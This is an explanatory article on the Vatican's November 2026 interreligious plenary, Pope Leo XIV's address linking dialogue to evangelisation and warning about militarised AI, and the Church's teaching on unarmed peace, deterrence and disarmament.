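# The Vatican's November 2026 interreligious plenary on unarmed peace, artificial intelligence and war

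## What was the November 2026 plenary, and who took part?

The Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue held its 15th plenary assembly in Rome from 24 to 26 November 2026. A dicastery is a department of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, and is roughly like a ministry. This one handles the Church's relations with followers of non-Christian religions. A plenary assembly brings together all of a dicastery's members to discuss its most important questions. This assembly discussed what dialogue between religions can contribute to educating people for an "unarmed and disarming peace". The phrase comes from Pope Leo XIV, head of the Church since May 2025, who means a peace that does not rest on weapons and that leads others to lay theirs down. Artificial intelligence was one of the meeting's five working themes. On the last day, Leo received the participants and warned them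 that the militarization of AI threatens peace.

The plenary was a meeting of Christians, almost all of them Catholic, to discuss how to conduct dialogue with other religions. The dicastery summoned its members and its consultors, who are expert advisers, and invited one guest from the World Council of Churches, according to *El Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso celebra del 24 al 26* (2026), a preview published by the conservative Spanish news site INFOVATICANA. The preview lists no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist participant. Consistent with that list, Leo XIV (2026) opened his address, in *Partecipanti alla Plenaria del Dicastero per il Dialogo Interreligioso*, by greeting cardinals, patriarchs, bishops, priests and "brothers and sisters in Christ".

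### The dicastery and its work

Pope Paul VI founded the office as the Secretariat for Non-Christians on 19 May 1964, during the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that sat from 1962 to 1965. The council did not adopt *Nostra aetate*, the declaration on non-Christian religions that now guides the office, until October 1965. John Paul II renamed the office the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue in 1988, and Pope Francis gave it its present name in 2022 in *Praedicate Evangelium*, the constitution that reorganised the Vatican's entire administration. This history comes from *Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue* (2026), a profile by the Catholic news outlet Exaudi. According to the same profile, a different department, the Dicastery for Promoting Christian Unity, handles relations with Judaism.

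The 2022 constitution requires the dicastery to ensure that dialogue with other believers develops in a spirit of listening and respect, and to promote peace, freedom, social justice and the protection of creation in the process. The dicastery works with the bishops of each country, mainly through their commissions for interreligious dialogue, and encourages Christians to study other religions and other believers to study Christianity. A foundation based at the dicastery pays for young people of other faiths to study in Rome before returning home.

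Much of the dicastery's visible output consists of annual greetings to Muslims for Ramadan, Buddhists for Vesak and Hindus for Deepavali, with similar messages to Jains and Sikhs. The May 2026 Vesak letter, *Buddhists and Christians for an "Unarmed and Disarming" Peace* (Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, 2026), already had the plenary's key phrase in its title. The dicastery also runs conferences. In June 2026 it brought Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jains and Sikhs together for two days at the Angelicum, a pontifical university in Rome, to discuss building fraternity in Europe, according to its closing-day communiqué (Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, 2026). Unlike the November plenary, this was a meeting between people of different religions.

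Cardinal George Jacob Koovakad, the dicastery's head, said in a September 2026 interview (summarised by Catholic Culture as *Cardinal Koovakad*) that the dicastery and its predecessors had turned an "intuition" of the council into a permanent part of the Church's structure. He said mistrust had given way to lasting friendships among religious leaders, shared schools and social projects, and joint declarations in the face of wars. He added that dialogue is "neither relativism nor syncretism", meaning that it neither treats all religions as equally true nor blends them. Francis described the same work more modestly when he received the plenary in June 2022, thanking its participants for labour that was "less conspicuous, and at times perhaps even a bit boring" (published by Exaudi as *The Pope*, 2022).

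### Plenary assemblies and the two-year rule

Under Article 26 of *Praedicate Evangelium*, the dicastery is to convene all its members for a plenary session every two years. It reserves "matters and questions of greater importance" for the session, and may also bring questions of general principle or anything else its head thinks the members should discuss together. The American site Catholic Culture quoted Article 26 in *Vatican dicastery meets to discuss interreligious dialogue and peace*, posted on the opening day.

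The dicastery has not kept to that interval. Francis received the participants in the previous known session on 6 June 2022 and remarked that the new constitution had only just come into effect. The theme was "Interreligious Dialogue and Conviviality", and by conviviality he meant living together without erasing differences. The 2026 plenary opened almost four and a half years after that audience, more than double the period in the rule. The Catholic Herald's *Authentic interreligious dialogue does not compromise the Gospel, says Pope* (2026) wrongly calls the November meeting the "annual" plenary. The rule does not require yearly sessions, and the dicastery has not held them.

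The gap does not necessarily break the rule. Catholic Culture's quotation omits some words right after "every two years", and the full article appears to let a dicastery's own regulations set a longer interval. The previous prefect, Cardinal Miguel Ángel Ayuso Guixot, died in November 2024, and Francis died in April 2025. Their deaths could explain a postponement in 2025, but not why no session met in mid-2024.

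The 2022 session was probably the 14th. Exaudi's text of Francis's speech gives it no number, so this figure comes from counting back from the 15th and assumes that there were no sessions in between. The 2026 programme supports that assumption, because the dicastery's secretary was to report on its activities over the past four years, roughly the time since June 2022.

### Dates and people

All the published dates for the plenary cover three days, from Tuesday 24 to Thursday 26 November. A two-day count would have to leave out the Thursday, when Leo received the participants in the Hall of the Consistory in the Vatican's Apostolic Palace. INFOVATICANA's report on the audience, *León XIV pide al Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso un diálogo* (2026), and EWTN News's report, published in Catholic World Report as *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), both give all three days.

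Koovakad presided over the plenary. He comes from Kerala in southern India, a state with large Hindu, Muslim and Christian communities, and trained for the Holy See's diplomatic service. For several years he organised Francis's journeys abroad and travelled with him. Catholic Outlook's *Cardinal Koovakad on Interreligious Dialogue in a Changing World* credits this experience with convincing him that dialogue is essential. Francis put him in charge of the dicastery in January 2025.

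Monsignor Indunil Kodithuwakku was responsible for the four-year review. He is a Sri Lankan priest and, as secretary, the dicastery's second-ranking official. He and Koovakad had co-signed the Vesak letter.

Dr Angeliki Ziaka was the guest from the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mostly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches to which the Catholic Church does not belong. The dicastery and the council have cooperated since 1977, and their staffs meet every year. Light of Truth's *Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue and WCC reaffirm common commitment* describes the February 2025 meeting, where they began preparing for the fiftieth anniversary of their cooperation in 2027. Their joint publications include *Education for Peace in a Multi-Religious World* (2019), whose subject is close to the plenary's theme.

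### The programme

The dicastery announced the theme in advance, with five perspectives from which the members were to approach it. The official English title was "The Contribution of Interreligious Dialogue to Educating for Unarmed and Disarming Peace". The Italian aggregator Zazoom, in *Dicastero per il Dialogo Interreligioso dal 24 al 26 novembre la plenaria* (2026), reproduced the announcement from Vatican News, the Holy See's own news service, with the full wording of the five headings. In English they run as follows:

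| Working theme | What the announcement adds |
|---|---|
| The geopolitical context | Political and ethical perspectives on peace |
| The theological foundations of peace and dialogue | Nothing further |
| Artificial intelligence and human relationships | Opportunities and challenges for human dignity in the digital age |
| Education and reconciliation | The role of education in healing memories, promoting dialogue and fostering spiritual and social reconciliation |
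| Prayer, spirituality and witness | Assisi as a model of peace |

The order moves from politics to doctrine to practice. "Healing memories" is a church term for dealing with communities' memories of past violence so that they do not feed new hostility. Assisi is the Italian town where John Paul II gathered leaders of many religions to pray for peace in 1986, forty years before the plenary.

The heading on artificial intelligence covers relationships and dignity, and opportunities as well as dangers, but does not mention weapons. Leo warned about AI in war in his address at the end, and several news reports highlighted that warning. Members may have discussed military AI under the first or third heading, since "political and ethical perspectives on peace" could include it, but the programme does not show that the dicastery planned a debate on the subject.

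After the talks, the participants were to exchange views in sessions organised by continent. INFOVATICANA's preview does not give the number of groups or their topics, and it is unknown whether they reported back to the full assembly. The arrangement suits an office that works through bishops' commissions in each country. A bishop from a place where Christians are a small minority faces different questions from one whose country is largely Catholic, and grouping people by region lets them compare circumstances that are at least somewhat alike.

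The preview describes the review, the talks and the exchanges in the future tense, so it shows only what was planned. It names no speaker for any of the five themes and gives no titles of papers. INFOVATICANA's report on the closing day covers the Pope's address but records nothing that Koovakad, Kodithuwakku, Ziaka or any other participant told the meeting. It also mentions no final statement, although the dicastery had issued a communiqué at the end of its June conference. Papers or conclusions may still appear, but for now Leo's address is the only substantial text from the plenary. A claim that "the plenary" condemned AI weapons, or agreed on anything about them, has no support beyond what he said to it.

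### The authority of Church documents

Leo's address draws on several kinds of text, and Catholics do not owe all of them the same assent. *Lumen gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church, sets out the general principle that Catholics should accept a pope's ordinary teaching with a "religious submission" of mind and will, even when he defines nothing infallibly. They are to judge how firmly he intends a point by the kind of document he chose, how often he repeats the teaching and how he phrases it. There is no official numbered scale, but the usual order of authority is clear enough.

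An encyclical is the most authoritative of the texts relevant here. It is a formal letter on faith or morals to the whole Church, and modern popes often also address it to all people of good will. Leo XIV (2026) wrote the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Pius XII insisted in 1950 that Catholics may not dismiss an encyclical on the grounds that a pope does not exercise his supreme teaching power in it.

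A papal message is tied to an occasion. Popes have issued one for every World Day of Peace, held on 1 January, since 1968, and Leo's message for 2026 is dated 8 December 2025. These messages mostly apply existing teaching to current events, for a public that includes governments. An address is even more modest. The pope speaks to one audience, often for a few minutes, and seldom tries to settle a point of doctrine.

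A dicastery's note comes from the pope's officials, whose authority derives from his. A recent example is *A Journey of Hope* (2026), on sixty years of *Nostra aetate*. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith issued it jointly with the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue and the department responsible for relations with Judaism. A doctrinal document from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith shares in the pope's ordinary teaching when he expressly approves it. A festival greeting such as the Vesak letter has no comparable standing.

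These ranks matter less when a pope's speech restates something he has taught more formally elsewhere. In the address of 26 November, Leo took his appeal to meet, talk and negotiate from *Magnifica humanitas*, and he referred to the 2026 peace message in his warning about leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. Both points therefore carry more authority than the address alone would give them. The ranks also apply only to teaching on faith and morals. An encyclical has no more authority than an address on empirical questions, such as whether armies are in fact handing these decisions to machines.

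Catholics argue about where some things belong in this order. A few weeks before the plenary, Koovakad claimed at the Antonianum, another pontifical university in Rome, that the 1986 Assisi meeting had entered the Church's ordinary teaching. That would give an event the kind of authority that Catholics more often discuss in connection with texts.

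## What did Pope Leo tell the participants, and why did he begin with evangelisation?

Leo told the participants that dialogue with other religions is part of the Church's mission to bring people to Christ, and that war, mistrust and new military technology make such dialogue urgent. He began with evangelisation, the Christian word for spreading the Gospel, and gave it a full paragraph, while artificial intelligence got one sentence out of roughly thirty. He did not explain this order, but the most likely reason is that some Catholics suspect that dialogue has replaced evangelisation, and the bishops he was addressing have to answer them at home. He was also following the Second Vatican Council, whose bishops had joined dialogue and evangelisation in the same way.

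### The address in order

Leo XIV began by calling the plenary's theme timely, since conflicts, mistrust and divisions keep straining the bonds of the human family. His next eight sentences were about evangelisation rather than peace. Quoting the First Letter to Timothy, he said that God wants to save everyone and bring everyone to the truth. He said this plan reaches its fullness in Jesus, who in John's Gospel calls himself the way, the truth and the life. For Leo, Christ is the source of the Church's mission and the light that guides its encounters with other religious traditions, in which it can recognise true and holy things. Dialogue expresses a mission that "consists in bringing others to an encounter with the Lord", in the English wording that Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo* reproduces. Leo concluded that dialogue understood this way "neither compromises the tenets of the Gospel nor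 weakens the Church's missionary vocation".

He then turned to the state of the world, and found it paradoxical that fear, rivalry and exclusion drive peoples apart while their connections multiply. He named armed conflicts, declining trust in cooperation among states, and the manipulation of religion for political ends as challenges to peace. He said that many people want concord but feel powerless, and he renewed his appeal to meet, talk and negotiate.

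Leo then warned briefly about AI, saying that technological advances are promoting its militarization and that decisions about life and death are increasingly left to machines. He named no weapon, army or company, and he did not ask governments for a treaty or a ban. He then argued that political agreements and smaller arsenals cannot achieve "integral disarmament" by themselves, because hearts and minds have to change as well. He gave religions an essential role in that change, including guarding against the temptation to "weaponize even thoughts and words".

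Leo devoted the last part of his address to education. He said concord is a gift of God, but people must also cultivate it by forming consciences, until respect for others becomes an inner disposition. He did not mention AI by name in this part, but he observed that fear and prejudice grow easily in digital environments, and he wanted a "culture of encounter" to help young people communicate responsibly.

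Leo closed by giving the task of dialogue to the whole Church. According to INFOVATICANA's summary, Catholics cannot leave dialogue to specialists. It needs room in families, parishes, schools and workplaces so that it becomes part of daily life and more than a tactic or an instrument. Leo asked each local Church to sow seeds of trust, mutual understanding and fraternity patiently and in ways that suit its circumstances. According to *Papa Leão XIV alerta* (Adibuah, 2026), the Brazilian printing of the EWTN News report, these seeds may bear fruit "with time".

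Leo supported most of these steps with earlier texts:

| Point in the address | Text that Leo cites |
|---|---|
| God wants to save everyone, through Christ | 1 Timothy 2:4; John 14:6 |
| Other religions contain true and holy things | *Ad gentes* 11; *Nostra aetate* 2 |
| Dialogue expresses the Church's mission | *Redemptoris missio* 55 |
| People who want concord feel powerless | The 2026 peace message |
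| The appeal to meet, talk and negotiate | *Magnifica humanitas* 222 |
| The great spiritual paths have a message of peace at their centre | *Magnifica humanitas* 223 |
| Machines increasingly decide over life and death | The 2026 peace message |
| Disarmament must reach people's souls | John XXIII's *Pacem in terris* 113 |
| People are tempted to turn thoughts and words into weapons | The 2026 peace message |
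| Concord is a gift of God | John 14:27 |

Leo relied on scripture, the council and John Paul II when discussing other religions. He mostly cited himself on current dangers, and his only older source there was John XXIII's 1963 encyclical. Although *Magnifica humanitas* is his encyclical on artificial intelligence, he took two passages about dialogue from it and cited the peace message for his warning about AI.

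### The texts behind the opening

The second section of *Nostra aetate* says that the Church rejects nothing that is true and holy in other religions, whose teachings often reflect "a ray of that Truth which enlightens all men". The next sentence says that the Church must always proclaim Christ as the way, the truth and the life. The section then urges Catholics to enter into dialogue and work with followers of other religions, and to preserve and promote the good they find among them. Leo's opening is close to a paraphrase of this passage, and he quoted the same verse of John in the same context.

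Leo took the phrase "seeds of the Word" from the eleventh section of *Ad gentes*, the council's decree on missionary activity, adopted in December 1965. The Word is Christ, as at the start of John's Gospel, and the image goes back to the second-century writer Justin Martyr, who used it to explain how pagan philosophers had reached some truths. The council told Christians living among non-Christians to learn their neighbours' national and religious traditions and to uncover these seeds "gladly and reverently". It also told them to find out through sincere and patient dialogue what riches God has given to other peoples, and to try to illuminate those riches with the Gospel. The phrase is a compliment to other religions, but the bishops wrote it in a set of instructions for Christian witness.

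John Paul II issued the encyclical *Redemptoris missio* in December 1990 because he thought missionary work was flagging. Early in the text he listed doubts he had heard, including whether dialogue had replaced mission. In section 55 he answered that dialogue is part of the Church's evangelising mission and does not conflict with proclaiming Christ. However, he said Catholics must keep dialogue and proclamation connected but distinct, and must not confuse or manipulate them or treat them as interchangeable. He also said that although Christ can save people who never join the Church, God still calls everyone to faith and baptism.

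Leo's argument depends on his using "evangelisation" in a broad sense. Two Vatican departments, including what is now the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, explained this sense in *Dialogue and Proclamation* (1991). There the word means the Church's whole mission, including simple presence, service to the poor, worship, dialogue and the open announcement of the Gospel. In the narrow sense, it means only that announcement. If Leo had used the narrow sense, he would have been saying that dialogue is a form of preaching, which John Paul II expressly denied.

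The reasoning is that God wants everyone to reach the truth, which Christians find in Christ, and has already left traces of it in other religions. A Christian who looks for those traces with respect, while living openly as a Christian, is already doing part of the Church's work. Announcing the Gospel is another part, and both serve the same end, so a Catholic can engage in dialogue without abandoning mission.

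This shows that the two are compatible in principle, but they may still compete in practice. A priest may earn a Muslim town's trust over twenty years by never mentioning baptism, and a bishop with few priests has to decide whether they will run a dialogue centre or found parishes.

### How he spoke to other audiences

Leo had presented dialogue differently a year earlier. On 28 October 2025 he spoke at a celebration of the sixtieth anniversary of *Nostra aetate*, before more than eighty representatives of Christianity and about a dozen other traditions, including Judaism, Islam and Shinto. *Interreligious dialogue is ‘way of life’ for Catholic Church, pope says* (Wooden, 2025) reports that he called dialogue a way of life and "not a tactic or a tool", words he returned to at the end of the 2026 address. He also listed four teachings of the declaration that he considered highly relevant today.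 In covering its passage on other religions, he moved from the ray of truth they often reflect to the invitation to dialogue, leaving out the sentence in between about proclaiming Christ. In the text the Holy See Press Office (2025) published, he also honoured "martyrs for dialogue", people who had died standing against violence and hatred.

The next day, Leo XIV spoke to a general audience that again included guests from other religions. In that address, *True dialogue is rooted in love, the only foundation of peace*, he described dialogue as an exchange between people who open themselves to one another sincerely and listen attentively. His example was Jesus's conversation with a Samaritan woman, whose people had a rival form of worship. The example supports both dialogue and evangelisation. Jesus asks her for water and takes her questions seriously, but he also tells her that her people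 worship what they do not know, and by the end of the story many Samaritans believe in him.

Leo emphasises friendship when he speaks to guests and mission when he speaks to Catholics, which could make a reader suspicious. But he did not present his own faith to the guests as one option among many. In 2025 he told them that authentic dialogue begins "not in compromise, but in conviction", and that people enter it while standing firmly in their own faith. He saved a further point for the Catholic audience, that the Church places dialogue inside its effort to bring others to Christ.

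That point mattered more in November because the plenary's members advise and direct the Church's dialogue, and Leo was about to ask them to spread it to every parish and workplace. A bishop who takes that request home will meet Catholics who want to know whether the Church still wants converts. He can answer them with Leo's paragraph on evangelisation, which has five citations.

### "A Journey of Hope"

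On 16 September 2026, ten weeks before the plenary, three dicasteries, including the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, raised the same difficulty in *A Journey of Hope*, their note on sixty years of *Nostra aetate*. They asked how Catholics can reconcile "fidelity to Christian identity" with "a sincere openness to otherness". They called this an abiding challenge and titled one part of the note "Persistent Resistance and Misunderstandings".

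The note's main addition to the three older texts is religious freedom. The dicasteries pair *Nostra aetate* with *Dignitatis humanae*, the council's declaration on that subject, and write that a respectful relationship with another religion can be sincere only if each side respects the other's freedom. They then ask for the same freedom for Christians who live as minorities. The principle protects both a missionary and a Buddhist who listens to the missionary and declines to convert.

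The note also says that *Nostra aetate* began as a text about the Church's relationship with the Jewish people. John XXIII met the French Jewish scholar Jules Isaac and afterwards asked Cardinal Augustin Bea to draft a text that would heal that relationship after the Shoah, the Nazi murder of Europe's Jews. During the council, the draft grew to include other religions. Leo had made the same point in 2025, when he called the chapter on Judaism the declaration's "heart and generative core".

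Critics can point to a tension in the note. The dicasteries write that the declaration marked "a profound change" in how the Church understood and expressed its relations with other believers, but their second chapter's title describes what followed as "a Continuity enriched by successive Popes". Both can be true, since a Church can change its attitude and then keep to the new one. But traditionalists object to the original change, so sixty years of continuity since then does not resolve their objection.

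### The objection that dialogue breeds indifference

The traditionalist complaint against indifferentism, the belief that one religion is as good as another, predates the Second Vatican Council. In the encyclical *Mortalium animos* (1928), Pius XI told Catholics that they could not approve of congresses open to believers and unbelievers of every kind, because the organisers assumed that all religions are more or less good. Traditionalists argue that if Christ alone saves, being wrong about him is the gravest error, and anyone who loves his neighbour will say so. When a pope stands among religious leaders and praises their traditions without saying this, they say, onlookers conclude that the error is harmless, so missionaries lose their motive and Catholics lose a reason to remain Catholic.

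Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who founded the traditionalist Society of Saint Pius X, saw John Paul II's 1986 prayer meeting in Assisi as the clearest example. When he consecrated bishops without the pope's permission in 1988, he gave resistance to "the spirit of Assisi" as one of his reasons.

This history explains why Koovakad's October 2026 remark that Assisi belongs to the Church's ordinary teaching is so contentious. Catholics are free to think a pope's decision to hold an event was unwise, but ordinary teaching calls for religious submission. If Koovakad is right, traditionalists who reject Assisi are rejecting Church teaching as well as criticising a pope's decision.

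They can fairly reply that an event has no wording, so nobody can say exactly what a Catholic would have to accept. Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI, conceded in *Truth and Tolerance* that many people had misinterpreted the 1986 meeting, and an event so easy to misread is a poor way to state doctrine.

Koovakad's position is stronger if he means what John Paul II wrote about the 1986 Assisi meeting. The pope told Vatican officials that December that the meeting was a visible illustration of the council's call to dialogue. In *Redemptoris missio* he added that he had meant it to confirm his conviction that the Holy Spirit prompts every authentic prayer. That conviction now has an encyclical's authority, but it does not follow that the guest list, the staging or the decision to hold the meeting has any. Leo XIV has kept up the connection with Assisi, sending his *Video Message of His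 Holiness Pope Leo XIV to the Participants* (2026) to an international meeting there on 27 October, but a greeting cannot settle how much authority the 1986 meeting has.

Church officials answer the wider charge by separating respect for people from agreement with their beliefs. In *Dominus Iesus* (2000), the Vatican's doctrinal office stated that dialogue presupposes the equal dignity of the participants, not the equality of their doctrines. Koovakad applied the same distinction in June 2026 to papal visits to mosques, synagogues and other non-Christian places of worship. In an interview reported in INFOVATICANA's *The Vatican official in charge of interreligious dialogue rejects the idea that* (2026), he said people should not take these visits as a sign that all religions are equivalent. Leo makes a similar distinction with the words "understood correctly", conceding that Catholics can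 misunderstand dialogue and that a mistaken version might do the damage traditionalists fear.

These replies are convincing about what the Church teaches, but weaker on the traditionalists' worry about what ordinary people conclude when they see a pope in a mosque. John Paul II took that worry seriously. In *Redemptoris missio* he named indifferentism as one of the most serious reasons for Christians' lack of interest in mission, though he blamed it on bad theology and continued to promote dialogue. We can't tell from the decline of mission whether he or the traditionalists are right about the cause, because Western missionary orders shrank in the same decades that Western churches emptied and colonial rule ended, and either change could have discouraged recruits.

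### The objection that dialogue tied to conversion is not open

Critics on the other side think Leo's first paragraph gives too much weight to mission. The American Catholic theologian Leonard Swidler argued in his "Dialogue Decalogue" (1983) that people should enter dialogue to learn and to change themselves, not to change the other side. By that standard, a participant whose organisation exists to bring others to Christ arrives with the outcome already in mind, and the partner may reasonably wonder whether the friendship is for its own sake. The phrase "Seeds of the Word" can also sound condescending, because it credits whatever is good in Hinduism or Buddhism to Christ, whom Hindus and Buddhists do not claim as its source.

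In June 2009 the American bishops' conference wrote in a note on relations with Jews that Catholics in dialogue always bear witness to Christ, and that this witness implicitly invites everyone to follow him. Jewish organisations, from Orthodox to Reform, protested that they could not take part in dialogue on those terms. In October the bishops withdrew the passage and said that their dialogue with Jews was not a disguised invitation to baptism. In 2015 the Vatican's commission for relations with Jews wrote that the Church neither conducts nor supports any institutional mission directed at Jews. The Church has made no comparable promise about the Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists with whom Koovakad's dicastery deals.

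Leo said that the Church's *mission* consists in bringing others to an encounter with the Lord, and that dialogue is one expression of that mission. INFOVATICANA's summary reports him as saying that dialogue itself consists in leading others to the Lord, but the full Spanish text below the summary is a better guide. If the summary were right, every interreligious meeting would be an attempt at conversion. Dialogue and proclamation would also become interchangeable, and John Paul II forbade treating them that way in the section that Leo cites.

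The official reply also appeals to honesty and freedom. A Christian who hopes that others will come to know Christ is more open if he admits it, and many of his partners in dialogue have similar hopes. Many Muslims, for example, regard inviting others to Islam as a religious duty. In *Dialogue and Proclamation*, the two Vatican departments wrote that each person must remain free to follow conscience, even if it leads to a change of religion. They also expected dialogue to leave Christians with fewer prejudices and sometimes a purer understanding of their own faith.

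Much of the dicastery's work has little to do with conversion. In August 2026 it held its first conference between Christians and Confucians, in South Korea. Adibuah lists the subjects as universal fraternity, virtuous leadership and ecological responsibility, which people can discuss without agreeing on who Christ was.

All this answers the charge of trickery fairly well, but it does not meet Swidler's standard. The Church accepts that a Buddhist may correct a Christian's prejudices or deepen his prayer, but not that the Buddhist may be right about Christ. Few committed believers of any religion would hold their central beliefs open in that way, so a dialogue that fully met the standard would exclude most of the people whose cooperation peace requires. In practice, partners need only be sure that a joint project against violence will not turn into a campaign for baptisms, and the Church's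 conduct in each place matters more for that assurance than Leo's wording in Rome.

### What the press chose to report

Reporters emphasized quite different parts of this short text. Observador's *Papa alerta para militarização da IA e defende diálogo inter-religioso* (2026), a report by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, put the militarization of AI first in its headline and dialogue second. That order is understandable for a general readership, but only one sentence in thirty concerns the militarization of AI. Directly under the headline, Lusa also reported Leo's view that dialogue does not weaken the Church's missionary vocation.

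EWTN News, in the report carried by Catholic World Report, said in its headline that dialogue can help disarm "hearts and nations". Its first sentence goes further, saying that Leo presented dialogue as essential to ending the arms race. In the address, however, he used the word "essential" for the role of religions and for education. The link to the arms race comes from John XXIII, who taught that disarmament must reach people's souls. Adibuah's article also joins that teaching to the appeal to local Churches, although Leo spoke about education between the two. The Brazilian newspaper *Gazeta do Povo* printed the same article under a headline saying that even thoughts are being turned into weapons, whereas Leo had spoken of a growing temptation to do this.

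The other Catholic outlets also led with mission, matching the order of the address, but some changed its tone. INFOVATICANA's headline has Leo asking the dicastery for a dialogue that does not dilute the Gospel, and The Catholic Herald wrote that he had "instructed" members that true dialogue cannot compromise the faith. Such wording suggests that the dicastery had been falling short. Leo said that dialogue, correctly understood, does not compromise the Gospel, which in context reads more naturally as a defence of the dicastery's work. Catholic Culture's headline came closest, keeping his qualification and calling dialogue, "rightly understood", an expression of evangelisation.

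## What is an unarmed and disarming peace, and does it rule out self-defence?

Leo's unarmed and disarming peace excludes threats as well as weapons, but he has not taken it to mean that an attacked country must surrender. He refers to "legitimate defense" in the 2026 peace message, and in *Magnifica humanitas* he upholds a right to self-defence while calling just-war theory outdated. He treats that right as a narrow exception, and Catholics disagree about how narrow it is.

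### The history of the phrase

Leo XIV first used the phrase on 8 May 2025, from the balcony of St Peter's Basilica. In *First “Urbi et Orbi” Blessing of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025), he greeted the crowd with the risen Christ's words, "Peace be with you", and described Christ's peace as "unarmed and disarming, humble and persevering". He attached no policy to it. The Italian is *disarmata e disarmante*, two participles of the same verb. *Disarmata* can mean "disarmed" as well as "unarmed", so the official English loses the suggestion of someone who had weapons and gave them up.

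In August 2025 the Vatican chose an "unarmed and disarming" peace as the theme of the next World Day of Peace. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (2025), which handles the Church's work on justice and peace, defined an unarmed peace as one "not based on fear, threats or weapons". By excluding threats, this definition rules out deterrence as well as fighting. The Dicastery defined a disarming peace as one that can resolve conflicts, open hearts and create mutual trust.

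Leo XIV (2025) gave the fullest account that December in *Peace be with you all*, the 2026 peace message. Its two main parts are named after the adjectives "unarmed" and "disarming".

Koovakad and Kodithuwakku adapted the idea for Buddhists in the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue's Vesak letter of May 2026. They wrote that this peace flows from "truth, compassion, and mutual trust", whereas Leo had called it the peace of the risen Christ. They paired Jesus's command to love one's enemies with the Buddha's saying that only non-hatred appeases hatred, and concluded that both traditions point to a peace that "disarms hearts before it disarms hands". A Buddhist can accept this without believing in the resurrection, so the phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" can be used between religions. But Leo expected such a peace to win eventually because of the resurrection, and the letter offers Buddhists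 no equivalent reason. For the November plenary, the dicastery made this kind of peace an aim of education.

### The two adjectives

Leo XIV bases the word "unarmed" on how Jesus behaved when soldiers came to arrest him. Peter tried to defend him by force, but Jesus told him to put his sword away. Leo writes in the message that this nonviolent response troubled the disciples more than the coming violence did, and that it still causes unease. He also calls Jesus's response an unarmed *struggle*, in real historical and political circumstances. He means to stop Christians from treating it as private piety, and he reminds them that they have too often been complicit in violence.

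"Disarming" describes the effect on other people. Leo's example is God coming into the world as a defenceless child, which he says has more power to change us than anything else. He applies the idea to states when he writes of the "disarming path of diplomacy, mediation and international law". A government that negotiates sincerely and keeps its treaties gives its neighbours less to fear, and so less reason to arm.

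Being unarmed and being disarming do not always go together. An unarmed person may disarm nobody, and Jesus himself died on the cross. People can also be disarmed by force, which is how John Paul II used the verb in his peace message for 2000. *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (Winright, 2026) quotes the message, which says that when an aggressor threatens to overwhelm civilians and nonviolent defence has failed, it is legitimate and even obligatory to take "concrete measures to disarm the aggressor". Leo, by contrast, wants the aggressor to lay the weapons down willingly.

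In *Martyrdom and Legitimate Defense* (Diakonos), the veteran Italian Vatican journalist Sandro Magister interprets an "unarmed" peace as a personal choice that may end in martyrdom, and a "disarmed and disarming" peace as a goal for civil society, where law should prevail over weapons. This would exempt governments from the harder demand to be unarmed, but Leo evidently applies that word to them too, because he put his criticism of military budgets and nuclear deterrence under the heading "An unarmed peace".

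### Integral disarmament

The idea that disarmament must change people as well as arsenals comes from *Pacem in terris*, which John XXIII (1963) published six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that because people commonly believe only an equal balance of arms can secure peace, countries add weapons when their rivals do, and feel entitled to atomic weapons if another country acquires them. People live in constant fear, and an accident could start a war that nobody would dare to begin deliberately. John therefore asks governments to reduce their stockpiles "all round and simultaneously", ban nuclear weapons, and agree on effective mutual inspection.

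In section 113 he adds that even this will fail unless disarmament reaches "men's very souls". He does not explain how it would fail, but a frightened government would suspect its rival of hiding missiles and hide some of its own. It would regard inspectors as spies, and if a treaty limited one weapon, it would invest in another. John concludes that lasting peace has to rest on mutual trust instead of equal armaments.

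The Italian peace community Sermig gives a more literal translation of the passage in *Not strength, but trust*. In that translation, disarmament without this inner change is "impossible or almost impossible", and people have to dissolve the "psychosis of war" in themselves. The "almost" matters because enemies have sometimes disarmed. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while distrusting each other deeply. They relied on inspections rather than trust, and President Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". But the treaty collapsed in 2019 after Washington accused Moscow of breaking it. States that fear each other can therefore still agree to disarm, but their treaties are fragile if they remain enemies.

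John never asked a country to disarm alone. Leo quotes section 113 in the peace message and cites it in the plenary address, but neither text repeats section 112's demand for simultaneous reductions under inspection. A reader who knows only Leo's texts could easily mistake integral disarmament for a call to disarm first and hope that others follow.

### The case against deterrence and rearmament

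Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses. Leo XIV objects in the message that it rests on "the irrationality of relations between nations", meaning relations that depend on fear and domination instead of law, justice and trust. Strategists would dispute the word "irrationality", since deterrence works only if the adversary calculates sensibly. But Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, explained in 1960 that some threats work by leaving something to chance. A leader's threat to deliberately start a war that would destroy their own country isn't credible, so the danger has to come partly from events that neither side fully controls.

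That is close to Leo's second objection, that an accident could set off a nuclear war, which he takes from John XXIII. Leo ends the quotation just before John concedes that the power of modern weapons "does indeed act as a deterrent". John thought deterrence worked but was still too dangerous to rely on. This is easier to defend than the claim that deterrence doesn't work, and Leo could have quoted the concession without weakening his argument.

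Leo's third objection is to military spending, which rose by 9.4% in 2024 to $2,718 billion, or 2.5% of the world's output, according to figures he cites from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. He blames concentrations of private economic and financial interests for pushing states in this direction, and in the same passage he condemns the military use of AI. His fourth objection is to the way rearmament affects people's thinking. He writes that schools, universities and the media now spread "a perception of threats" and teach an idea of security based only on arms, when they should be keeping alive the memory of the twentieth century's victims. If integral disarmament requires a change of heart, these campaigns make it harder to achieve.

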